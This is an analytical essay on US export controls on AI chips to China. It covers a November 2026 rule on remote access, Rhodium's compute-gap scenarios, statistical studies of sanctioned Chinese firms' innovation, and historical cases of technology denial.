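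The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The patterns suggest that developers trained these models on Blackwell chips, advanced processors that Nvidia may not export to China. The fingerprints don't show whether the chips were smuggled or lawfully rented in Malaysia.

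Even with those qualifications, the achievement is considerable. Chinese models have been about six months behind American ones, though China has had perhaps a sixth as much total compute. In their August report, Goujon and colleagues rated the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but only at parity with China in models.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from evading the chip controls by renting access to chips. Days earlier, Huang had resigned over reports linking him to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List the same day.

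Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100s and applies to linked data centres as one. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the same limit as 330 newer, faster chips. DeepSeek's training run, known for using few resources, needed nearly three times the computing power allowed without a licence.

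The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data-centre operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which leaves a large part of ordinary Chinese internet business unaffected. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised countermeasures, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

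The rule also stopped some Chinese designers from having their chips made abroad without individual licences. TSMC has since suspended some of their advanced orders and steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes. This pushes those designers towards SMIC, whose factories were already nearly full.

Chinese companies responded within two weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes how the three companies are revising their 2027 plans. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips. It may now give Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips, chiefly Huawei and Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs. Alibaba will spend more with T-Head. ByteDance will spend more on chips of its own design and keep buying from Huawei and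 Cambricon. None of the three has settled the amounts, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

This is the clearest recent evidence that denying technology shifts demand to domestic makers. But the sources also doubted that Chinese factories could fill the orders, and three of them expected total AI investment by China's cloud companies to slow. Alibaba may cut its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

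The large companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more. A person familiar with the company told The Business Times that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. These forecasts come from people with an interest in softer rules, but the delay is plausible for a small company with no chips in reserve.

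### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. The looser one would let Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington would enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium tests each policy with a weak and a strong expansion of China's own chip production. It measures the ratio of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies. The percentages below invert that ratio to show China's compute relative to America's.

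| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese expansion | 2030, strong Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Stricter | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

For a given level of domestic expansion, strict controls leave China with less compute in 2030. Losing foreign compute reduces China's total by the equivalent of about 14 per cent of the American total if domestic expansion is weak and 13 per cent if it is strong. Moving from weak to strong expansion adds almost the same amount. These calculations assume the American total is the same under both policies, and Rhodium's ratios are rounded, so the two effects may be less close in size than they appear.

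Rhodium treats export policy and the expansion of China's chip industry as independent, so it leaves out the effect that critics of the controls worry about most, that controls might speed up the expansion. The assumption most favourable to the critics is that strict controls cause the strong expansion and looser ones cause the weak one. On that assumption, China has about 40 per cent less compute in 2027 under strict controls than under looser ones, but by 2030 it has a fifth of America's compute under either policy.

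That assumption is also too generous. SMIC and CXMT lack tools more than they lack customers, so extra orders would give them only limited help in expanding. Strict controls probably account for only part of the difference between Rhodium's weak and strong cases. If so, China would still be worse supplied in 2030 than with access to American chips.

The argument that chip denial will backfire therefore has to rest on what happens after 2030 or on lost leverage. The first argument has some merit. If China reached a fifth of American compute mostly with its own chips, it would have working factories and experienced engineers, and no foreign government could cut off its supply. It might then grow faster in the 2030s than if it had reached the same level by renting. Rhodium's scenarios end too early to test this.

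Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is the most likely outcome, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. That could be the worst outcome for Washington if repeated threats kept Chinese companies investing in substitutes while loose enforcement kept them supplied.

### Nvidia, Huawei and Anthropic

Huang argues that tighter controls would speed China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Huawei's Xu Zhijun made a similar prediction in March 2023, when he said that China's chip industry would be reborn under American sanctions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Nvidia wants to sell in China and Huawei gains if Washington believes that its controls are futile.

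Beijing's conduct is better evidence for the mechanism that Huang describes, because a government that blocks the H200 to help domestic chipmakers must think that Nvidia's chips would hold them back. But the same conduct weakens the case for his policy. American sales cannot keep China dependent if Beijing blocks the chips, and Beijing can limit any imports it allows to the quantities that Chinese chipmakers can't supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 rule in January by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Ten months later, Nvidia had made modest sales under the rule in only one quarter.

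Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude, thinks the next few years matter most. As Rhodium summarises its case, AI may within months begin to help build its successors with little or no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, the United States should use its lead in compute now, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will come too late to matter. Anthropic also favours limits on how fast the most advanced AI develops, and argues that the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. It also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the Chinese companies that would lose chips.

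Others besides Anthropic reason this way. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy that is half export controls and half American investment. It is meant to widen the compute gap before anyone reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate, also presents the controls as important to preserving America's lead.

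ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from an American law and economics centre, treats the whole dispute as one about timelines. That is mostly right, since the sooner someone expects decisive advances, the more Rhodium's 12-fold gap in 2027 matters and the less it matters who makes the chips in 2035. But the dispute also depends on how much a gap in compute affects capability. The six-month lag in Chinese models suggests that a large gap in compute has so far produced a small gap in capability. If that continues under the new rule, the controls will achieve less than Anthropic hopes, even if its timeline is right. Moonshot's expected delays are an early sign that the capability gap may widen.

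Leverage is also hard to keep. Until November, Chinese companies depended on American chips in foreign data centres, which is close to what Huang recommends, so the rule hurt them quickly. But Washington could not use this leverage without giving Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance a reason to depend less on the United States.

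## What statistical studies of sanctioned firms show

Economists have tested the claim that denying technology to a rival speeds up its technological development by comparing hundreds or thousands of Chinese firms before and after an American restriction, rather than studying a single famous firm such as Huawei. Most of these studies find that controls cut trade and shrink the affected firms. They disagree about whether those firms then innovate more, largely because they examine different controls and measure different outcomes.

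### Comparing two changes

Nearly all of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose firms that lose an American supplier file 10 patents a year before the export control and 16 a year after it. The rise of six doesn't show the control's effect by itself, because Chinese firms in general were filing more patents. If similar firms that kept their suppliers went from 10 to 13, the economist attributes the other three to the control. This assumes that patenting in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the control. Researchers can check whether it did so before the control, but not whether it would have continued to.

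Statistical studies solve part of the selection problem that comes with single cases. A study of every firm that imported a product includes the ones that gave up, so it can estimate an average response. But governments choose whom to sanction. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that more productive firms and those with larger state subsidies were more likely to end up on the US Entity List. Researchers try to correct for this by matching each sanctioned firm with a similar unsanctioned one, but they can match only on characteristics they can observe. Firms that collapse may also drop out of the data.

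The result also measures only the difference between two groups of Chinese firms, not the effect on China as a whole. If a listed firm hires engineers away from an unlisted one, the gap between them widens even though China has gained no engineers. If unlisted firms start replacing American parts because they fear being listed next, the gap understates the control's effect.

### The 2007 China Rule

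*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best statistical evidence that denial raises innovation. It examines a rule, issued by BIS in June 2007, that required a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to a military use in China. The 2006 draft covered 77 product groups. After public comments, officials reviewed each item's military usefulness, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it, and they dropped 18 groups. The remaining 59 included jet engines, computer-controlled machine tools, lasers and telecoms equipment.

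Liu and colleagues compare firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only from the 18 dropped ones. This is much fairer than a comparison with the average Chinese firm, because both groups were buying foreign goods that Washington had considered restricting. But officials dropped some products because China could get them elsewhere, so the comparison is still not random.

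The table shows the estimated effects on about 10,000 importers and on a separate group of Chinese firms that supplied the controlled products. The last two columns show how many firms did each activity at all before the rule, and the rule's effect in percentage points.

| Outcome | Change in amount | Firms with any before 2007 | Change in that share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5% | 27% | −18.2 |
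| Controlled goods imported from anywhere | −55.4% | 53% | −10.1 |
| R&D spending | +49.1% | 32% | +3.6 |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | 12% | +2.8 |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% | 2% | +1.1 |
| Suppliers' patent applications in controlled technologies | +361% | 2% | +4.4 |

Imports from the United States fell by a very large amount for a rule limited to military uses. Many US exporters, especially smaller ones, could not work out which Chinese customers had military ties and avoided the risk. Total imports of these goods halved, so other countries did not fill the gap. The importers' patents on unrelated subjects also rose by 41.6 per cent, so the firms were doing more than copying the missing parts. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

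The response came mainly from private firms, exporters and firms that had already filed patents. The sample included too few state-owned firms to say much about them. Firms with no earlier R&D responded about as strongly as the others, which suggests that a lack of R&D experience was less of a barrier than one might expect. Firms that did not export increased their R&D but not their patenting.

The percentages make the response look larger than it was. The suppliers' rise of 361 per cent is about 0.07 extra patents per firm per year, or roughly a hundred a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group. The estimated rise is probably also too high, because Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so any firm that entered the business because of the rule is counted as if it had always been a supplier.

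Two further checks weaken some of the results. With a more closely matched comparison group, the rise in R&D spending is no longer distinguishable from zero. With a comparison group built from a weighted mix of firms, R&D spending still rises, but the increase in total patents is no longer clear. The rise in patents in the controlled technologies is the only result that holds in both checks, and it holds only weakly in the second. The second check uses about a third of the data, so its lower precision isn't surprising.

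Some of the gap between the two groups may also come from a surge in patenting. Hayakawa and Yang point out that China had a patenting boom from 2007 to 2011, and that makers of telecoms equipment and computers were especially inclined to file patents for strategic reasons. Electrical and telecoms goods were among the largest categories under the 2007 rule but not among the largest that officials dropped. The boom probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the closely matched estimate allows each industry its own trend and still shows more patents.

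### Firms on the Entity List

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), studied firms that the United States put on its Entity List between 2013 and 2019. It matched each listed firm with unlisted firms in the same sector that had a similar patent history. After listing, a firm's patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent. The fall was 14.0 per cent when applications were weighted by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of quality.

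The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents overall. Firms that already held many patents suffered less. The paper also finds that patenting fell modestly in fields that use the sanctioned technology and rose modestly in fields that feed into it. That rise fits how the suppliers responded in 2007.

Several other papers report that being put on the Entity List made firms innovate more. Zhang, Lee and Lou's *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (2025) studied companies on the Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found significant increases in patent applications and R&D. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports gains at sanctioned firms and also at their Chinese competitors and suppliers, with the largest gains at state-owned firms. Private firms gained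 the most in the 2007 study, but it included very few state-owned firms, and the state has probably directed more of the effort to replace imports since 2018.

Hayakawa and Yang offer a reason to distrust some of these results. Many of them are based on "R&D intensity", which is R&D spending divided by a firm's total assets. In their sample, also from the stock exchanges, R&D spending did not detectably change in the year firms were sanctioned, while assets fell by about 6 per cent. A firm can therefore become more R&D-intensive just by shrinking. A second estimation method did not confirm the fall in assets, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

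Researchers also found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 per cent, with the increase going mainly to firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Firms that could still hope for a licence built up inventories instead. The subsidies and the inventories may each have prevented cuts in R&D.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports the largest losses. The study, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, followed 149 listed firms between 2012 and 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58 per cent on average, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. It had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which indicates whether a firm can meet its long-term debts. The losses grew with time, with revenue down 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after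 five, although only firms listed before 2020 had been on the list that long.

The finding on solvency is weaker than it sounds because the sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, which leaves out most of those that failed quickly. The losses may be overstated because Albertson and colleagues cannot see whether a listed firm moved its business to a new company under another name. The firms were also much smaller than Huawei, with about 640 employees on average before listing.

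The MITRE results don't settle whether sanctions increase or reduce innovation, because a firm that loses half its revenue can still file more patents. But such a firm has less money from sales to spend on research and depends more on the state to pay for it.

### Why the results on innovation differ

| Study | Control | Firms and years | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on 59 product groups | Importers, 2000–2013 | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% |
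| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | Firms that patent regularly, from 2006 | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | Stock-exchange companies, 2017–2022 | Patents and R&D up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2018–2022 | Stock-exchange companies, 2015–2022 | No clear change in R&D |

The type of control probably matters most. The 2007 rule took away certain goods but left a firm's customers, partners and reputation mostly intact. An Entity Listing names the firm, usually covers everything subject to US export rules, and frightens off collaborators. A firm would likely do more of its own research under the 2007 rule and less after an Entity Listing, especially if Americans had been doing part of the research.

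The samples also differ. Publicly traded companies have better access to capital than most. The United States added many of those in the later studies to the Entity List after 2019, when Chinese customers and officials were much more eager to replace American technology than in 2013.

Which patents a study counts can also change its result. Liu and colleagues count both invention patents and utility models, a type of patent that is easier to obtain. Cao and colleagues count only invention patents, and only from firms that had patented in at least three years. A firm that responded to denial with many small improvements would look innovative in Liu's study but might not in Cao's.

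Tariffs complicate the later studies because they began in 2018, just as the Entity List started to grow quickly. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that greater exposure to US import tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings. Comparing firms within the same industry and year removes some of the tariffs' effect, but listed firms that exported a lot to the United States faced both tariffs and export controls.

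The studies suggest that denial pushes research towards the missing product, especially among firms that could supply it. Whether the sanctioned firm itself becomes more inventive depends on what else it has lost.

### Where the lost sales went

American exporters lost more than the sales the controls blocked. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined US companies whose Chinese customers the US government had put on an export-control list. In the weeks after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would predict, a loss of $130 billion across 156 companies. Their revenue then fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 7.1 per cent. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would pass the goods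 on, and did not find replacements elsewhere within three years.

The Chinese firms adjusted faster. They lost American suppliers and replaced them with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Companies outside the United States that were already selling to them, particularly in allied countries, earned more. Investors seem to have expected the switch to Chinese suppliers, since *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that shares in the Chinese suppliers of listed firms rose by about 3.5 per cent relative to the market. These findings do not show how good the new suppliers' products were.

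A weaker American industry would also help a rival catch up, so the size of the damage matters. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined R&D spending, patents and investor calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm. This is compatible with the New York Fed study, which also found no clear reduction in investment. Booming demand for AI chips elsewhere has probably hidden much of the chip industry's loss.

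The study closest to the AI chip controls is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre. It uses monthly trade data up to August 2024 to study four rounds of US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, issued between 2020 and 2023. US chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent compared with products and destinations that the controls did not cover. US equipment exports showed no clear change. Other countries' exports of equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, with the largest increases from the European Union (139 per cent), Singapore (94 per cent) and Japan (65 per cent). Under a stricter version of the test, the overall increase was about 37 per cent.

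Part of the increase was stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls. The threat of denial therefore sped up China's access to foreign machines for a while, and those machines now help Chinese factories replace foreign chips. Taiwan was the exception, as its exports of both chips and equipment to China fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the American chip industry.

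They found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production. This is weak evidence about AI chips, because most of that production is older types of chips that the controls don't cover.

### Cotton and rare earths

Two studies from outside the US–China rivalry also find that cutting off trade can start an industry. The first concerns France during the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade barred British cotton yarn. Smugglers could reach some parts of the French Empire more easily than others, so protection varied by region. Réka Juhász (2018), whose work Liu and colleagues cite as a precedent, found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning mills and that the effect lasted long after the wars ended.

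This is good evidence for the strong claim, at least for self-supply, because without the blockade French buyers would have gone on importing cheaper British yarn. But the blockade was France's own policy, and it shut out a competitor's product while French spinners already had access to the machine designs. In both respects it resembles Beijing's blocking of Nvidia's chips more than Washington's refusal to sell them. China's chipmakers, unlike the French spinners, also can't get the best machines.

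In the second case, China imposed the restrictions. In 2010, during a territorial dispute with Japan, it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and other products. According to Albertson and colleagues' summary, Laura Alfaro and co-authors (2025) found that innovation and exports surged outside China in the industries that use these metals heavily. New sources of supply also appeared.

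The countries China cut off included some of the world's most advanced economies, so they were well placed to respond. They innovated without becoming self-sufficient, and fifteen years later China still refined most of the world's rare earths. Some of the Chinese patents in the studies above may well also reflect innovation that did not bring self-supply.

### What patents leave out

A patent is a legal claim to an invention, and its owner doesn't have to make the product, let alone make it cheaply and in quantity. CXMT, for example, could hold many patents on high-bandwidth memory without raising its yield. Liu and colleagues found that the number of patents examiners later granted also rose after 2007, and the World Bank paper uses citations to give more weight to important inventions. These checks help filter out worthless filings, but they don't measure yield or cost.

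Patent counts also depend on where firms expect to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, compared with other fields. This was presumably because the Americans had less to protect in a market that was closing to them, not because they had become less inventive. The World Bank study partly avoids this problem by counting each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it.

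R&D spending has a different weakness, since it measures effort rather than results. A firm may spend 50% more on R&D to recreate a part it used to buy and gain nothing else. This can still be worth paying for if a government wants self-supply, but it isn't evidence of faster progress.

The studies compare sanctioned Chinese firms with other Chinese firms, not with Intel or TSMC, so they don't measure whether sanctioned firms are catching up with the world's best. A firm could file 40 per cent more patents than another Chinese firm and still fall further behind the leaders, which also keep improving. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the innovation they found led to lasting technological upgrading or higher productivity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but nobody can observe how large that gap would be if Huawei were still free to buy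 from TSMC.

### Which results apply to AI chips

The direction of several effects probably carries over. Buyers who lose an American product turn to Chinese suppliers, and those suppliers do more research on it. China's rising share of its own market for AI chips and chipmaking tools fits both findings. The trade data also suggest that controls on equipment let a lot through until allies join them.

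Effect sizes estimated from the 2007 rule will overstate how much the same demand can help suppliers under the controls in place since 2022. In 2007, a Chinese supplier of a controlled product had a new market and could usually still import what it needed to serve it, because the rule applied only to military uses. The controls since 2022 also restrict the suppliers, and SMIC and CXMT lack the machines to fill their orders.

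The chip controls are also harder to study. The 2007 rule and the Entity List left many similar Chinese firms unaffected, and researchers used those firms for comparison. The October 2022 chip rules apply to every Chinese company that might want an advanced AI chip, so there is no unaffected group. Bonnet and colleagues instead compared products and destinations, which works for trade but can't show how Chinese chipmakers would have developed without the controls.

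The World Bank's finding about American partners may hold less strongly now. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with the research papers where they had appeared. The share of those phrases found in papers from China rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China has led overall since 2021. By 2025 it also led in semiconductors and AI, but was still slightly behind in high-performance computing.

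If Chinese firms rely less on American science, a listing that cuts them off from American inventors should now do less harm than it did in the 2010s. But shared phrases only track where ideas circulate. They don't measure who can build the machines, because much of the factory knowledge needed for lithography and high yields never appears in a paper.

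## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares eleven denials. The years run from the denial to the first substitute that worked, which usually came well before self-supply.

| What was denied, and when | What existed before | Other suppliers | Years to first working substitute | Distance from the frontier | What stayed imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: cryogenic engine technology, 1993 | Small test engines, the C12 design, some Russian drawings | Russia, for finished stages | 20 | Copy of a 1960s Soviet engine | Seven stages; special materials at first |
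| India: Canadian reactor support, 1974 | A Canadian reactor, others half-built, drawings | Soviet Union, for heavy water | 7 to finish a Canadian unit, 10 for an Indian-built one | Load factors among the world's lowest until the mid-1990s | Uranium; heavy water at first |
| Pakistan: Canadian reactor fuel and support, 1976 | A Canadian reactor; probably a half-built fuel factory | None until 1989 | Under 4 | Fuel worked, but the reactor ran at 12% in 1978–83 | Zirconium alloy until 1993 |
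| Pakistan: French reprocessing plant, 1978 | Blueprints | None; China declined | No similar plant by 1990 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pakistan: enrichment equipment, late 1970s | Stolen Dutch designs | Western firms that kept selling parts | Unclear | Good enough for weapons | Some parts and materials |
| Pakistan: F-16s, 1990 | A fleet of F-16s | China, North Korea, Russia | 20 for the JF-17 | Light fighter; Pakistan bought F-16s again in 2006 | Russian engine, Chinese technology |
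| India: larger Cray, 1987 | A four-processor laboratory machine | Inmos, then Intel, for processors | Under 4 | Perhaps one to two times a single-processor Cray | Processors |
| Soviet Union: computers and chipmaking machines, from 1950 | Controls are older than the industry | Legal exceptions, smuggling | Not datable | 7–8 years in mainframes, 4–6 in microprocessors | Chipmaking machines |
| China: Intel parts for Tianhe-2, 2014–15 | Probably an accelerator design | None used | 3 | 70% of the peak speed of Intel's current part | Intel's main processors |
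| China: TSMC-made phone chips, 2020 | Huawei's own designs; SMIC's early 7-nanometre work | Qualcomm, for 4G chips | 3 | About 5 years behind TSMC | Lithography machines |
| China: AI chips and tools, 2022 | Huawei's first Ascend chips | Weakened Nvidia chips, rental, smuggling | 0 | 3–4 years behind Nvidia, under 4% of its output | Most HBM; lithography machines |

Sunway TaihuLight is missing because the 2015 ban did not cover its builders.

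Pakistan's reactor fuel, India's PARAM, the Matrix-2000 accelerator and Huawei's phone chip each took three to four years. In at least three of these cases, the target could still buy the part it would have found hardest to make. C-DAC bought its processors from Britain, SMIC already had ASML's lithography machines, and Pakistan presumably imported the alloy tubes for its fuel. A quick substitute is therefore partly a sign that the denial was narrow. But the cryogenic engine and the JF-17 also relied on imports and took about twenty years each, so imports alone don't explain the speed.

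### Six conditions

Cases that fit an explanation badly are a better test of it than cases that fit it well, because with eleven rows and six possible explanations, it is easy to find one that fits any single case.

Nearly every target that built a substitute had already worked on something similar. The JF-17 is the main exception, and there China supplied the experience. An earlier programme looks close to necessary, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the substitute will be ready. The cryogenic engine shows this most clearly: ISRO had worked on such engines on and off for 22 years when Russia suspended the transfer, and it needed another 20. Much of the earlier work was on a different engine, because ISRO had set aside its own, simpler design when it signed with the Soviet Union. C-DAC, by contrast, did not exist when Washington refused the larger Cray. Earlier work seems to help when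 it is on the exact thing that suppliers then refuse, as at SMIC.

Some of the programs benefited from designs or samples that had already been transferred. Stolen designs were essential to Pakistan's enrichment plant, and Russian stages and drawings helped ISRO. PARAM fits this pattern least, because C-DAC copied nothing from Cray and was still among the quickest. It took a different route to the same computing speed, which is possible in computing more often than in rocketry or nuclear engineering.

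The Soviet Union had the most samples of any target and still fell behind in chips, but some transfers served it very well. In 1982 Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold it nine precision milling machines for about $17 million, disguised in the export papers as simpler equipment. It used them to cut quieter submarine propellers. An essay from the Takshashila Institution reports that the submarines became twenty times quieter and that the US Defense Department put the cost of compensating at $30 billion. The essay credits the machines with the whole change, which is probably too generous, since propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise. Nine machines were enough to make a military difference because a navy needs a few hundred good propellers at most. A chip industry needs millions of good chips, and the Soviet one remained years behind despite more than 2,500 diverted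 chipmaking machines.

A second supplier preserves access to a denied technology but reduces the need to make it at home. Tarapur kept running because France, China and Russia took over its fuel supply, and Pakistan replaced its F-16s largely by turning to China and North Korea. India never had to make its own processors, because other countries kept selling them. Market Business News' *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* reports on an October 2026 working paper by the economists Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão. In their trade model, coordinated controls cut a target's imports of the controlled goods substantially more than American controls alone, but this result doesn't show what the target then builds.

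India's heavy-water reactors are the worst fit for the idea that a target of technology denial needs a second supplier to recover. For most of the time after 1974, nobody would sell India a replacement for Canada's design help. India still finished the reactors, though slowly, because it had the drawings and its own factories.

China has plenty of state money and protected buyers. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* lists three national chip funds, of $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, and treats their growth as evidence that the controls backfired. The second fund was about a third larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been about $38 billion, so by this crude estimate the 2022 controls can explain roughly $9 billion of it. The rest continued a policy already under way.

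Funding did little for Chinese toolmakers until their customers feared losing foreign suppliers. The Soviet computer industry fits worst with the idea that protected buyers help domestic makers, because its customers were captive for decades and its products remained late and unreliable. Funding cuts were one reason. Another was that a Soviet ministry had no second domestic maker to turn to, whereas Tencent can choose between Huawei and Enflame.

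A product with many specialised production steps gives suppliers more places to cut a target off. By that measure, Huawei's phone chip should have taken much longer than ISRO's rocket engine, but the chip took three years and the engine took twenty. The chip fits this condition worst because foreign suppliers had already sold SMIC the machines for nearly every step. The condition works better if it counts only the steps that the target can neither do nor buy. Pakistan's reactor fuel had at most one such step, making the zirconium alloy, while Chinese AI accelerators have at least two, fine lithography and high-yield HBM production.

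The cases differ in whether a country needed only a working product or had to catch up with a leader that kept improving. India's cryogenic stage was twenty years late and copied a 1960s design, yet it was still launching satellites in October 2026. Catching up in chips means improving faster than the leader for years. The Soviet Union did not manage this in mainframes, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to manage it before 2030.

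The French reprocessing plant fits this condition worst. The technology was stable, Pakistan had blueprints, and a plant finished ten years late would have been just as useful, but Pakistan built nothing similar in that time. It probably needed one less because enrichment offered another route to a bomb.

How close a denied country gets to the frontier seems to depend most on whether the technology it is pursuing stays fixed or keeps advancing, and on how many steps the country can neither do itself nor buy. The other conditions mostly affect whether it builds anything at all, and how soon.

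### The Takshashila framework

Goswami arranges his four factors in two grids, one for the denying side and one for the target.

| Grid | Position | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying side | High control, high cooperation | Iron Gate | Nuclear technology |
| Denying side | High control, low cooperation | Fragile Bloc | Supercomputers |
| Denying side | Low control, high cooperation | Paper Wall | Biotechnology |
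| Denying side | Low control, low cooperation | Hollow Threat | Encryption in the 1990s |
| Target | Strong research, other partners | Resilient Transformer | India in space |
| Target | Strong research, few partners | Determined Innovator | India's nuclear programme |
| Target | Weak research, other partners | Dependent Opportunist | Pakistan |
| Target | Weak research, few partners | Vulnerable Dependent | North Korea in chips |

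The Pakistani entry matches the case record well, since Pakistan mostly switched suppliers. The supercomputer entry also matches well, although Goswami dates that denial to the 1998 sanctions, seven years after C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000.

The two Indian entries fit the dates less well. Goswami expects a target with strong research and no partners to progress more slowly than one with partners. India took seven to ten years to finish its first reactors without Canada, but twenty to fly its own cryogenic stage, even though Russia was selling it complete ones. ISRO's changes of plan explain some of the delay, and the engine was harder to copy than the reactors. The grid leaves out both factors because it rates a country's research in general instead of its progress on the denied item.

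The Iron Gate also had gaps. The Soviet Union sold India heavy water, and Pakistan bought enrichment parts in the West for years. Denial was more effective for uranium ore, which India could not import in quantity until 2008. Goswami describes that year's agreement with the United States as close to an admission of defeat by the countries denying India technology. That is true of their attempt to make India give up its weapons or accept full inspection, but less true of electricity, since India's reactors were running at half power for lack of fuel when it came to the agreement.

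Goswami also describes a "strategic reversal", in which denial ends up strengthening the target. His main historical example is the American embargo on China after it entered the Korean War in 1950. By his account, the embargo pushed China towards the Soviet Union, which supplied 156 major industrial projects that helped China test a nuclear weapon in 1964 and launch a satellite in 1970. The timing does not fit this account well, since China and the Soviet Union had signed their alliance in February 1950, months before China entered the war. And if the embargo did speed up China's development, it did so through an exceptionally generous second supplier, which Chinese chipmakers do not have today.

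Goswami is inconsistent about where the present chip controls belong. In one passage they seem at first to belong with the Iron Gate, but in another he thinks the allies cooperate too unevenly for that. He expects three to five years of large gains for the United States, Chinese chips good enough for most civilian and military purposes by 2030, and parity within about a decade. The first two forecasts are reasonable. The third rests on a comparison with India's space programme, except that he expects progress to be "much faster". Neither grid accounts for how quickly the frontier moves.

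His advice has the same problem. He recommends limiting denials of emerging technology to five to seven years for target countries with strong research. For the October 2022 controls, that would mean lifting them between 2027 and 2029, when Epoch AI expects Huawei still to be three to four years behind. A time limit makes more sense when the goal is fixed, because the denial then loses most of its value once the target country has a working copy.

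### Can controls be too strict?

Jiho Yoon and colleagues (2026) modelled export controls using game theory, which studies decisions in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises their finding that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let the rival keep getting around the rules. In their model, the best policy lies in between, with carefully chosen enforcement and compliance costs that firms can bear.

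The lax half fits the way Chinese companies bought weakened Nvidia chips and rented better ones abroad.

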